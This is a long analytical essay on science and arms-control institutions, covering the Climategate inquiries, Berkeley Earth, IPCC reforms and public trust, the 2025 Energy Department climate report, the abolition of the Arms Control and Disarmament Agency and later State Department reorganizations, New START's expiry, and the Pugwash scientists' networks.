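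That defense works for the temperature record, since a skeptic can run the team's code without trusting its members. It works poorly for the deleted emails, where the main questions were what Jones had done and why. Russell and colleagues found evidence that he or others might have deleted emails to keep them from future requesters, but Russell later said he had not asked Jones directly, because doing so would have meant asking him to admit an offense. A prosecution was impossible anyway, because the law allowed only six months to begin one. After the election, a new House of Commons committee complained in January 2011 that nobody had properly investigated the deletions, but thought it was time to move on.

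Lord Oxburgh's panel had a different weakness, in that it spent too little time to check 20 years of CRU's research. The House of Commons committee expected the panel to judge whether that research was sound, which Russell's team had declined to do. But the panel's main conclusion, quoted in *Panel rules out malpractice by climate scientists* (Johnston, 2010), ruled out deliberate malpractice. Its seven members spent about 15 person-days at the university and read 11 papers, which they said the Royal Society had helped to choose. Montford objected that the society had let CRU suggest them. Inside Climate News' *Climate Scientists Cleared of Malpractice Accusations in Hacked Email Case* reported that the panel also criticized CRU for not always using the best statistical methods, so it was hardly a whitewash.

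### Berkeley Earth

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had publicly attacked the "hide the decline" graph and doubted the existing temperature records. In 2010 he started the Berkeley Earth project, in which a group of outsiders checked those records. Its donors included a foundation set up by the oil billionaire Charles Koch.

Muller's team examined the skeptics' main complaints about the temperature record, which were that scientists chose stations selectively, adjusted readings by judgment and mistook the heat of growing cities for global warming. The team used about 39,000 stations, several times as many as CRU. Where a record jumped because somebody had moved or replaced a thermometer, the team's software split the record in two and treated each part as a separate station. The team also compared the global trend from all its stations with the trend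 from only those far from any built-up area, and found almost no difference.

In October 2011 Berkeley Earth reported that the land had warmed by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, which agreed closely with the older records. Muller announced the following year that he now thought humans had caused almost all of the warming. Judith Curry, a climate scientist who had worked on the project, considered this conclusion much weaker than the first because it relied mainly on how well the temperature curve matched the rise in carbon dioxide.

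Berkeley Earth's result is persuasive because Muller had expected to find problems, but it persuaded few other skeptics. Anthony Watts, who ran a popular skeptical website, had promised in March 2011 to accept whatever the project found. He then rejected the result, objecting to the period it covered and to the publicity before peer review. The project also did not test the tree-ring reconstructions, which were the subject of the most famous email. The US National Research Council had reviewed those in 2006. It had high confidence that recent decades were the warmest in 400 years, but considered it only plausible that they were the warmest in a thousand.

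### The glacier error and the IPCC's reforms

As the inquiries were starting, the IPCC had to withdraw a claim about the Himalayan glaciers. Its 2007 volume on the effects of climate change said that they were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. The source was a report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article based on an interview with one scientist.

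Simple arithmetic should have raised doubts about the 2035 date. A glacier 100 meters thick that thins by half a meter a year would last about 200 years. To vanish between 2007 and 2035, it would have to thin seven times as fast. Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but it was not corrected. When an Indian government paper disputed fast melting in November 2009, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010. The date had not appeared in its summary for policymakers or its volume on physical science, so the mistake did not affect the evidence for warming.

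In March 2010, Pachauri and the UN secretary-general asked the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. A committee led by the economist Harold Shapiro reported in August that the process had worked well overall but that its management had not kept up with its importance. The IPCC had no policy on conflicts of interest, and its rules for using sources outside scientific journals were vague and poorly enforced. Some IPCC authors had also expressed high confidence in statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to be disproved.

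By the end of 2011 the IPCC had adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, a procedure for correcting errors, and clearer rules on sources and on expressing uncertainty. It also created an executive committee and limited future chairs to one term. The InterAcademy Council had recommended a limit of one assessment, but Pachauri, who had already led one, stayed until 2015. The next two assessments caused no scandal on the same scale, which is mildly encouraging, though large errors had been rare before the reforms too.

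### Did the public lose trust?

Unlike the asteroid false alarms, Climategate happened between two comparable surveys. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared nationally representative samples of Americans from autumn 2008 and the weeks around New Year 2010. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71 to 57 percent. Trust in scientists for information on the subject fell by about 8 percentage points, though they remained the most trusted source.

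Fewer than a third of respondents had heard about the emails, and about half of those, or roughly 15 percent of adults, said the story had lowered their trust in climate scientists. Leiserowitz and colleagues conclude that the scandal had a significant effect, mainly on conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values. But people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and someone who had always distrusted climate scientists could easily say the emails had deepened that distrust. *Climategate Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists*, by Maibach, Witte and Wilson, has the same problem. It reports a January 2010 survey of weather presenters, and its result still matters because many Americans get their climate information from them.

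Other evidence suggests that the emails explain only a small part of the fall. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said there was solid evidence that the Earth was warming also fell from 71 to 57 percent, but this happened between April 2008 and early October 2009, before the emails were published. In the surveys by Leiserowitz and colleagues, trust in television weather reporters and the news media, who had not written the emails, fell at least as much as trust in scientists.

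The recession is a better explanation for the timing. US unemployment rose from 6.5 percent in October 2008 to about 10 percent a year later. The political scientists Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal found in three decades of polls that concern about the environment usually falls when jobs are scarce. They found a similar pattern in Europe, and predicted in 2012 that belief in global warming would recover with the job market. By September of that year, belief was back to 70 percent in the Yale and George Mason surveys that Leiserowitz helps run.

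The effect of party politics is harder to separate from that of the scandal. The Obama administration was pushing a climate bill through Congress in 2009, which gave conservatives a reason to doubt the science and to pay attention to the emails. In the Pew survey, belief in global warming fell among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, so partisanship cannot explain all of the decline, but it may explain much of what Leiserowitz and colleagues attribute to the emails.

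Interest in the scandal soon faded. William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith tracked Google searches for skeptical phrases, such as those calling global warming a hoax. In 2014 they reported that searches spiked sharply around the email and glacier stories, but they found no effect lasting more than a few months. Searches measure curiosity rather than belief. The affair also lasted longer in politics. In February 2011 the US House of Representatives voted 244 to 179 to stop funding the IPCC, and the measure's sponsor cited the emails. The Senate rejected the spending bill that contained it.

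### The Energy Department's report of 2025

The main challenge to climate science came from bloggers and campaigners in 2009, when governments held the inquiries, and from the US Department of Energy in July 2025. Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five scientists and economists known for doubting mainstream conclusions, who wrote a report of about 150 pages in a few months. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that the damage would probably be smaller than most people thought and that strict limits on emissions could do more harm than good. The department released the report on the day the EPA proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public.

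Two of the five, Curry and the economist Ross McKitrick, had been involved in the earlier dispute. McKitrick had written the most detailed criticism of CRU submitted to the Russell review. Both now had the government's backing, but they faced the kind of scrutiny they had demanded of others.

More than 85 scientists, organized by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a reply of over 400 pages within five weeks. They reviewed the report chapter by chapter and said it cited studies selectively and misrepresented several of them. The National Academies used their own funds for a separate review and concluded in September 2025 that the evidence of harm was beyond scientific dispute. Both groups could do this work without the Energy Department's cooperation because the studies were public.

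Secrecy hurt the government's side this time. Two advocacy organizations sued the Energy Department for assembling the group in private, and the department disbanded it that September. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires balanced membership and open meetings.

The EPA repealed its finding in February 2026 despite the rebuttals, relying mainly on the argument that the law had never given it the power to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles. Its officials may have judged that a scientific argument would fail in court. If so, the scientists' credibility affected which argument the government chose but not its decision to repeal. In the same period, the administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC.

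## The abolition of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

Many American specialists in nuclear treaties worked at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) until Congress abolished it as part of a bargain over a treaty the agency had helped negotiate. Most such specialists work for the government, whereas many of the scientists who responded to the Energy Department's climate report in 2025 worked at universities, where the department could not close their offices.

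### Why Kennedy wanted a separate agency

President Eisenhower first put arms control under a White House adviser, Harold Stassen, who clashed with the Secretary of State. In 1960 the administration gathered the work into what was effectively a bureau of the State Department. John F. Kennedy, who had accused Eisenhower of not taking arms control seriously, signed the law creating ACDA in September 1961. Thomas Graham, who had been ACDA's general counsel for many years, later told a Senate subcommittee that Kennedy's adviser John McCloy had testified, in effect, that arms control was too important to be "buried in the State Department" (Graham, 2008, *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process*).

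The case for an independent agency was that the State and Defense Departments had other jobs to do. Diplomats are supposed to maintain good relations with other countries, so an official who wants to confront Pakistan about nuclear weapons is a nuisance to the State Department bureau that deals with Pakistan. Graham says the bureau usually wins such arguments. The Defense Department seeks security by building weapons. Kennedy's advisers rejected both departments as homes for arms control, according to *In Memoriam*, a 1997 Arms Control Association editorial by Spurgeon Keeny. With a separate agency, the President would hear the argument for arms control even if he then rejected it.

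Robert Lovett, a former defense secretary, told Congress that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency could become "a Mecca for a wide variety of screwballs" (quoted in Krepon, *ACDA*).

The agency's director advised the President and the Secretary of State, and had a seat at the National Security Council when it discussed arms control. ACDA negotiated treaties, paid for research, employed its own scientists and lawyers, and reported to Congress on whether other countries were keeping their agreements. It was small, with a budget of $61.2 million in 1995 and about 200 staff to transfer when it closed.

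### The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1962 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests for four years. They were stuck on underground tests, because instruments could not reliably distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, and the Soviet Union would not accept the inspections that might have shown which it was. ACDA drafted a second treaty that banned tests only in the air, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance. The Americans and British presented both drafts that August and said they preferred the full ban. The three countries signed the limited one a year later.

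James Goodby, who worked on the test ban at ACDA, argues in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that without the agency Kennedy would probably have put off the key decisions until a second term. The other departments had sensible priorities of their own. Secretary of State Dean Rusk preferred a declaration against spreading nuclear weapons, and the heads of the armed services said in July 1963 that even the limited ban was against the national interest. But Goodby thinks the British prime minister's persistence mattered as much as ACDA did, and that nothing would have happened without Kennedy's interest.

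ACDA's next project was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Much of the State Department wanted a jointly run NATO nuclear fleet instead. Graham says ACDA was almost alone in the executive branch in arguing for the treaty, which might never have existed without an independent agency. Goodby traces the treaty partly to Rusk's interest, so "almost alone" may be too strong. Graham and Goodby both worked for ACDA. Even in Goodby's account, the agency kept a proposal alive while powerful State Department officials pushed a competing one, which is what Kennedy had set it up to do.

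### How the agency lost its standing

ACDA's director Gerard Smith led the talks with the Soviet Union that produced the first strategic arms agreements in 1972. Senator Henry Jackson attacked the agreements, and the next year the Nixon White House cut the agency's budget by 30 percent. A new director, Fred Iklé, rebuilt it within a few years. Under President Carter the agency helped lead the next round of talks, but Michael Krepon, who worked there at the time, recalls that it "never felt independent" beside the much larger departments. Under President Reagan its directors were as often opponents of arms control as supporters.

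The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992) dated ACDA's decline to the previous 14 years. By 1992 the most influential advisers on arms control worked at the State Department, as did most of the ambassadors who negotiated treaties. Experienced staff had left, often for other agencies, and ACDA had much less money for research. It still knew more than anyone else about chemical weapons, nuclear proliferation and multilateral talks, but had lost its advantage in other areas. The Stimson Center doubted that the Chemical Weapons Convention, then almost ready for signature, would have got that far without ACDA. It also thought the other agencies' record on proliferation was weak.

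ACDA declined partly because it had succeeded in training people, who then took their knowledge elsewhere in the government. A president who wanted a treaty could now get one without the agency. The first President Bush and his Secretary of State, James Baker, made rapid progress with the Soviet Union by working with a few senior officials and bypassing everyone else. The treaties of the Reagan and Bush years are good evidence that arms control can succeed while ACDA is weak, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when the President and the Secretary of State are not interested, which is when an independent advocate would matter most.

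### The price of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Clinton administration's State Department tried to absorb ACDA in 1993. The Defense Secretary's office and the Energy Department defended the agency, the White House stayed neutral, and the attempt failed. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, Jesse Helms of North Carolina became chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He wanted to fold ACDA and the agencies for foreign aid and public information into the State Department. John Holum, ACDA's last director, recalls in the 2005 article *Looking Back* that Helms called ACDA and its mission "Cold War relics". Holum held him off in 1995 with help from the President and Vice President. That year the agency led the successful American effort to make the NPT permanent, and in 1996 it finished negotiating a full ban on nuclear tests.

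Helms got his leverage from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making and owning chemical weapons. The United States had to ratify it by early 1997 to join as an original member and help design the inspections, and Helms's committee could hold it back. In December 1996 the White House told Holum that ACDA could not remain independent. All four of his assistant directors had left by early 1997, and Helms could ignore any nominees to replace them. Holum asked his closest advisers whether to "negotiate or fight", and they all chose to negotiate. President Clinton announced the merger on April 18, 1997, and the Senate approved the convention six days later.

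Helms took credit for the abolition, but both of Clinton's Secretaries of State, Warren Christopher and Madeleine Albright, had been eager to take over the agency, according to the Arms Control Association's 1999 editorial *Not with a bang but a whimper*. ACDA was therefore easy for the administration to give up. Graham adds that campaigners outside government showed limited interest. Congress had once protected ACDA as its own creation, but by 1997 too few members still felt that way.

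Congress approved ACDA's merger into the State Department in October 1998, as part of a huge spending bill, and it took effect on April 1, 1999. Dean Rust, who had worked at ACDA for more than 25 years, describes the staff's T-shirts in an oral history published by ADST, an association that records diplomats' memories. The shirts had the caption "She went before her time" and showed an ocean liner labeled ACDA sinking into a sea labeled State Department.

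The trade is easier to defend than the staff's distress suggests. An arms control agency exists to produce agreements, and the convention was an important one. Its members have since destroyed all the chemical weapons they declared. If Helms would have blocked it, saving ACDA would have left the United States without a say in how the inspections worked. The convention was permanent, but so was the loss of the agency, and the administration had spent the previous four years explaining why that loss would be a mistake.

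### What each side expected

Supporters of the merger wanted different things. Tierney (1995), who had worked at ACDA, wrote *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He argued that existing treaties would take decades to carry out, which left too little to negotiate, and that no agency should exist to promote one approach to national security. He wanted to divide ACDA's work among the State, Defense and Energy departments. But he conceded much of Kennedy's argument by also proposing two new independent commissions, one on verification and one on proliferation, whose advice would be free of the departments' biases.

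The merger was never likely to save much. Rust, who helped plan it, says that ACDA and the State Department overlapped very little.

Holum hoped for more influence. The day before the agency closed, he told reporters that the merger was happening by consent because Albright had agreed to protect an independent voice for arms control, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Absorption of ACDA Into State Department* (1999). A new under secretary of state would attend National Security Council meetings on arms control and could disagree with the Secretary there. The under secretary could also send the President memos, which the Secretary had to forward but could attach comments to. Clinton had put the right to attend the meetings into a presidential directive so that it would outlast him.

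Joining a large department had practical benefits too. When Rust worked for ACDA, State's country specialists did not always return his calls. Once he was their colleague, he found them much easier to reach. He also pointed out to his unhappy coworkers that human rights and drug policy had no agencies of their own.

Keeny correctly predicted in 1997 that "such an unnatural bureaucratic arrangement cannot long endure". The arrangement worked for the last 20 months of Clinton's term, but President George W. Bush then gave the job of under secretary to John Bolton, who disdained formal arms control, and the special rights fell out of use. In *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again* (2013), Holum concluded that the merger he had negotiated had failed.

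Holum's main example is the nuclear cooperation agreement that American officials negotiated with India from 2005 to 2007. India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT. The State Department's proliferation experts objected that helping India would make the treaty seem to apply only to America's enemies. The department wanted better relations with India, so their objection went no further, whereas an ACDA director could have taken it to the President. He admits that the agreement would almost certainly have gone through anyway, though perhaps with stricter conditions.

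The effect of the merger is hard to separate from that of the Bush administration, because a president who disliked treaties could have appointed a hostile director to an independent ACDA, as Reagan did. Graham reasonably answers that the agency's structure survived when Nixon cut it down, so Iklé could rebuild it a few years later. Inside the State Department, a Secretary with no interest in arms control could remove the structure itself. On this view, independence did little for ACDA in bad years except keep it in existence, but that is important for work that has to outlast several presidents.

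### What happened to the specialists

Nobody lost a job on the day ACDA merged into the State Department. About 200 people from ACDA and another 50 or 60 already at State moved into two new bureaus, one for arms control and one for nonproliferation, and in 2000 Congress added a third for verification. By October 2004 the three bureaus had 440 positions, including those held by contractors, administrators and people on loan.

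That year the State Department's inspector general found the work badly divided. Staff in the nonproliferation bureau had too much to do, while some in the arms control bureau were embarrassed by how little they had. The inspector general recommended merging the two bureaus, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice merged them in 2005. The arms control bureau had lasted six years and had two assistant secretaries, according to the Office of the Historian's *Assistant Secretaries of State for Arms Control*.

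Congress's auditors examined the results in GAO's *State Department* (2009). The table combines all the bureaus affected.

| Positions | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total | 440 | 434 |
| Senior executives | 27 | 20 |
| Staff just below senior executive rank | 64 | 80 |
| Foreign Service officers (career diplomats) | 48 | 43 |
| Vacant Foreign Service posts, included above | 8 | 12 |

The total number of jobs barely changed, so the claim that arms control withered must rest on something else. The critics are right that senior posts disappeared, although the rank just below gained more posts than the top rank lost. Some offices still shrank sharply. The office responsible for the NPT and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, lost 9 of its 14 staff. A senior official told the auditors, as an example of efficiency, that the department had cut the staff working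 on strategic arms talks with Russia from 22 people in three offices to 4 in one.

Low promotion rates help explain why talented people might stay away. In 2004 and 2005, about 12 percent of Foreign Service officers in the nonproliferation bureau were promoted each year, compared with 40 percent in the regional bureaus. After the merger, only two officers in the new bureau were promoted in three years. The civil servants who knew the technical details seldom got to lead.

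GAO could not say how much expertise the department had lost, because the department had set no goals for keeping experienced staff. Several officials told the auditors that the loss was serious. The broader claim of atrophy rests mostly on similar testimony. Graham, Holum, Rust and Keeny all worked at ACDA, and Holum relied on *Organizing for Arms Control* (Ratz 2013), which drew on case studies and interviews. Former staff are most likely to know who left and what expertise those people had, but they are also likely to regret the agency's abolition.

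New START is the best available test of whether the United States lost its ability to negotiate arms control treaties when ACDA closed, and it suggests that it did not. American negotiators completed the treaty with Russia in about a year, and the two presidents signed it in April 2010, 11 years after the closure. Either enough experts remained at the State Department or the government could borrow them from elsewhere. But many of them had probably learned their trade while ACDA existed, so the treaty is weaker evidence of whether the State Department was training their successors.

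In October 2010 the Obama administration reorganized the bureaus again, moving much of the arms control work into the verification bureau so that negotiators would plan for verification from the start. Golan-Vilella reports in *State Dept. Restructures Arms Control Bureaus* that Senator Richard Lugar objected to combining the people who negotiate agreements with those who judge the other side's compliance. Negotiators want a deal and may be too ready to believe that compliance can be verified. ACDA had kept the two jobs in separate bureaus, although both answered to the same director.

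### The 2025 reorganization

In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that he would cut the State Department's domestic staff by 15 percent and again combine the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball, 2025) reports that the department had already reorganized this work four times since the late 1990s. Current and former officials told Kimball that the merger would probably reduce the government's capacity, because it left one assistant secretary to do the work of two. That official's under secretary would also take on counterterrorism and the fight against drug trafficking.

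Two former officials, Schwartz and Wier (2025), saw the merger differently in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*. They thought the division between the bureaus had been arbitrary, and that a more powerful under secretary might win more arguments inside the department. They expected money and staff to matter much more than the organization chart, and they blamed Russia and China for the lack of new treaties.

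In July, the department sent layoff notices to 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers, according to *State Department cuts broader than anticipated, include diplomatic security* (Kingston, 2025). Arms control depends heavily on civil servants, who held almost nine in ten of the bureaus' own permanent posts in 2008. But the notices covered the whole department, and it is unclear from the totals how many went to arms control experts. At least one went to a senior adviser on chemical and biological weapons who managed programs worth more than $50 million, according to the adviser's own account in The Foreign Service Journal (2025).

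Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno defended the changes before the Senate in March 2026. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (2026), he said that the two old bureaus had often been at odds and were now "integrated, aligned, and complementary". Holum had argued in 2005 that such clashes improve policy because they force senior officials to hear both sides. Most of the successes DiNanno listed for the new bureau concerned nuclear trade, visas and export controls. He said talks with other nuclear powers were making progress, but did not say how many people the bureau had to conduct them.

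### After New START

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on February 5, 2026. For the first time in decades, no treaty limits the two countries' strategic weapons. During the war in Ukraine, Russia had stopped sending the required data and allowing inspections, but the State Department estimated that it had not gone far over the limit, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*.

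New START ended because its terms allowed only one extension, which President Biden had used in 2021, not because of a shortage of experts. President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year. Rubio said that a new agreement was impossible without China, which refused to take part. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months while the two sides talked. An independent ACDA could have urged President Trump to accept Putin's offer, but Trump heard that advice anyway from Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START and made the case publicly to a Senate committee.

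Expertise will matter more if serious talks begin. On the day New START expired, President Trump wrote that "our Nuclear Experts" should work on a better treaty, according to The Cipher Brief's *After New START*. Gottemoeller and the administration both want Russia's shorter-range weapons included, and she favors a limit on all warheads. Such a limit would be much harder to verify. Under New START, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile at its base. But the United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 warheads, many of them in storage, and an inspector would need some way to confirm that a container holds a real warhead without learning how the warhead works.

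The State Department would not have to do all of this itself, because the Defense Department employs the inspectors and the Energy Department's laboratories design the instruments. But American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's bases in March 2020, at first because of the pandemic, and never resumed. Gottemoeller has found Chinese experts willing to discuss nuclear risks in unofficial talks, even while their government refuses to negotiate.

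## Pugwash and scientists' networks on nuclear risk

Gottemoeller found Chinese experts willing to discuss nuclear risks in unofficial talks, which follow a method that scientists developed in the 1950s. The best-known example is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began with a single donor and no statute or agency, yet still oper
ate more than 25 years after ACDA ended.

### From a manifesto to a conference

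In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout, killing one of the crew. The test drew many scientists into public argument. British officials denied that fallout endangered health, but Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had left the Manhattan Project and was studying radiation in London, openly disagreed.

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death, along with nine others. The manifesto called on scientists to "assemble in conference" to assess the danger from nuclear weapons (Russell and Einstein, 1955). Russell planned to hold the meeting in India, but the Suez crisis of 1956 prevented it. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born steel magnate, offered to pay if the scientists met in his birthplace, the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia, according to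 McMaster University's *The Pugwash Conference*.

By the official count, 22 people from ten countries attended the first Pugwash conference in July 1957. The organizers left a 23rd attendee, the left-leaning Australian physicist Eric Burhop, off the list to make the group look more centrist, because they were already worried about their credibility.

### How the network worked

*The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes a small organization that tightly controlled its meetings. A committee of five, from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, decided whom to invite, where to meet and what to discuss. Rotblat ran the organization from London until 1973 on what he called a "shoestring" budget. Participants came as individuals and talked in private for three to five days, then published a joint statement. A physicist could therefore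 try out an idea without committing his government to it or seeing it reported in the press.

The conferences had grown to 175 people by 1962, too many for a frank conversation, and in 1964 Pugwash added study groups on subjects such as European security and biological weapons. American and Soviet members also met separately in a smaller offshoot, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group. By 1967 there were 22 national groups, which followed events at home and reported to the committee.

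Pugwash depended on participants to inform their governments when they got home. Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser, attended Pugwash meetings. Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet group, wrote in 1972 that the meetings mattered because people who knew the problems well could discuss them and afterward unofficially inform the responsible government bodies.

### The 1963 test ban

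British Pugwash's *Pugwash history* claims that the conferences contributed to the limited test ban of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They could have contributed to the test ban in two ways.

The scientists influenced the treaty partly through public opinion. The historian John Krige, reviewing Kraft and her colleagues' work in Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), *Article Review Forum No. 852*, notes that even the State Department's short history of the treaty links its origins to public attention to fallout. Rotblat and other founders of Pugwash had helped to attract that attention. The accident itself and a mass protest movement had also drawn attention to fallout, and nobody can say how much of the pressure came from the scientists.

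The other route was more direct. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed "black boxes", sealed automatic seismic stations that would record tremors inside each country and reduce the need for foreign inspectors. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, apparently drawing on this proposal, offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year.

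But the governments never agreed on the number of inspections, and the limited ban they signed did not cover underground tests, so it needed no black boxes. Pugwash's best-documented contribution was therefore to the failed negotiations over underground tests.

Scientific training did not guarantee agreement either. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, shows that when the American and Soviet governments sent experts to discuss seismic detection in 1959, the experts interpreted the data along national lines. The Americans repeatedly stressed the limits of any monitoring system. American opponents of a test ban claimed that the Soviet Union could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 300 by setting off a bomb in a huge cavern, so that a 30-kiloton explosion would look like one of 100 tons. Three physicists who later worked on the problem consider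 that claim exaggerated.

### The case against missile defenses

In the 1960s, American members of Pugwash tried to persuade their Soviet colleagues that missile defenses could be dangerous. Suppose two countries have 1,000 single-warhead missiles each, and one of them builds a defense that can stop 100 warheads. The defense would be almost useless against a full attack. But if the country that built it struck first and destroyed 900 of the other side's missiles, the defense could stop the remaining 100. The other country would therefore have good reason to build more missiles, or to fire early in a crisis.

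Matthew Evangelista, a Cornell political scientist and the leading advocate of the view that such networks mattered, says the Soviet participants did not accept this reasoning at first and the Americans had to work hard to convince them. The mathematician Jeremy Stone went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited missile defenses.

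*Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) presents a report that Evangelista found in a Moscow archive as a Soviet assessment of what Pugwash had accomplished. In the report, Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with six agreements, including the ABM Treaty. He was trying to persuade the government to keep supporting his group, so he had reason to overstate its success. Still, the report suggests that he expected Soviet officials to find the claim plausible.

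Soviet leaders also heard the argument against missile defenses through official channels. In June 1967 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, made it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it. Evangelista himself lists other reasons for cooperation, including the cost of the arms race and the rough equality of the two arsenals. The scientists probably helped Soviet specialists understand the case against defenses, but there is no good evidence that the treaty would have failed without the scientists' help.

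### The 1986 monitoring project

The clearest example of a route from scientists to legislators is a project that the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Pugwash did not run the project. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), who took part in it, describe it in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*.

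The new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped his country's nuclear tests in August 1985, and President Reagan declined to join him. Two months later, at a conference in Copenhagen, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov proposed that private groups set up their own laboratory to detect explosions. Velikhov was a vice president of the Soviet Academy and a close adviser to Gorbachev. In May 1986 Thomas Cochran of the NRDC suggested joint seismic stations around the main test sites in both countries. Velikhov got his government's approval over a weekend, and American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on July 9.

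The teams brought instruments that could record higher frequencies than earthquake studies usually use. This helped because an earthquake can hide a small nuclear test at lower frequencies. In seismograms from a Norwegian array in 1979, the signal from a distant earthquake dominated the lower frequency band, but a half-kiloton Soviet nuclear test stood out as a sharp peak in the higher band. The teams later set off chemical explosions near the test sites to measure how well the local rock carried high-frequency signals.

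In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who had worked on the measure, recalls in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that even supporters of a test ban had thought it had no chance. He says this changed because of Gorbachev's moratorium and Cochran's agreement to monitor it inside the Soviet Union. American hawks had often demanded such monitoring.

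The Reagan administration disliked the project. According to The Online Gadfly, a personal website, Assistant Defense Secretary Richard Perle called it an "absurd ... private excursion", and the government halved its funding for unrelated research by one of the scientists. But von Hippel and colleagues recall that the NRDC chairman's connections in the administration helped speed up the export permits.

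The evidence is stronger here than in the Pugwash cases because every step has names and dates, and the vote came about a month after the seismologists arrived. But most of the account comes from people who took part, and it is hard to separate the effect of the stations from that of Gorbachev's moratorium. The Senate also did not agree for another six years. The Soviet Union no longer existed when President George H. W. Bush signed a law suspending tests in October 1992, and its end had weakened the case for testing regardless of what the seismologists could detect.

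One of the largest results began at a workshop in Washington in October 1991, where the MIT physicist Thomas Neff suggested directly to a Soviet deputy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, that his country dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Mikhailov soon became Russia's minister of atomic energy. Over 20 years the resulting deal disposed of 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, and supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear power plants.

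### Persuasion or state control

Skeptical historians point out that many participants were not free to speak for themselves. Krige summarizes research showing that Soviet authorities chose who could attend from Eastern Europe and decided whether topics were suitable. The Chinese Communist Party told its delegates what to say and questioned them when they came home. China withdrew after testing its first bomb in 1964, and the historian Gordon Barrett argues that it had attended partly to hide its nuclear plans. The Czechoslovak group asked Pugwash not to discuss the Soviet invasion of its country at a meeting in 1969. The committee refused, and the group's participation ended.

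Western governments used lighter methods. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of ACDA's advisory board to pursue separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Krige thinks Wiesner needed no instructions, because he could be relied on to present views already under discussion in Washington.

State control of the Soviet delegates is strong evidence that Pugwash was not an independent community of scientists, but much weaker evidence that it lacked influence, because officials in Moscow were more likely to listen to a delegate they had chosen. State control does make agreement in the meetings hard to interpret. Soviet delegates might have supported the black boxes because their colleagues had persuaded them, or because the Kremlin wanted to test an offer it was already considering. Khrushchev's letter three months later fits both explanations.

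The ABM Treaty supports Evangelista's argument better than the test ban does, although it is less clear how the decision was reached. Soviet participants initially rejected the American view of missile defenses, so when they later accepted it, they were probably not just repeating a position that Moscow had already adopted.

In *The paradox of state strength* (1995), Evangelista argued that a transnational community of disarmament supporters had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on testing and missile defense in the 1980s. Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access, while American scientists had to compete with many other groups. After 1989, Soviet scientists could promote their views more freely, but they had less effect. If he is right, these networks owed much of their success to an unusual political system.

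Kraft and colleagues are more cautious. They think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may also have influenced policy directly, but many of the documents that could settle the question are still classified.

### Why the network lasted

Pugwash cost little to run. Rotblat saved on travel by holding conferences close to major scientific meetings in time and place, and in the 1960s the host country's academy of sciences usually paid for the event. Pugwash was also not a government agency, so a senator could not demand its abolition in exchange for supporting a treaty.

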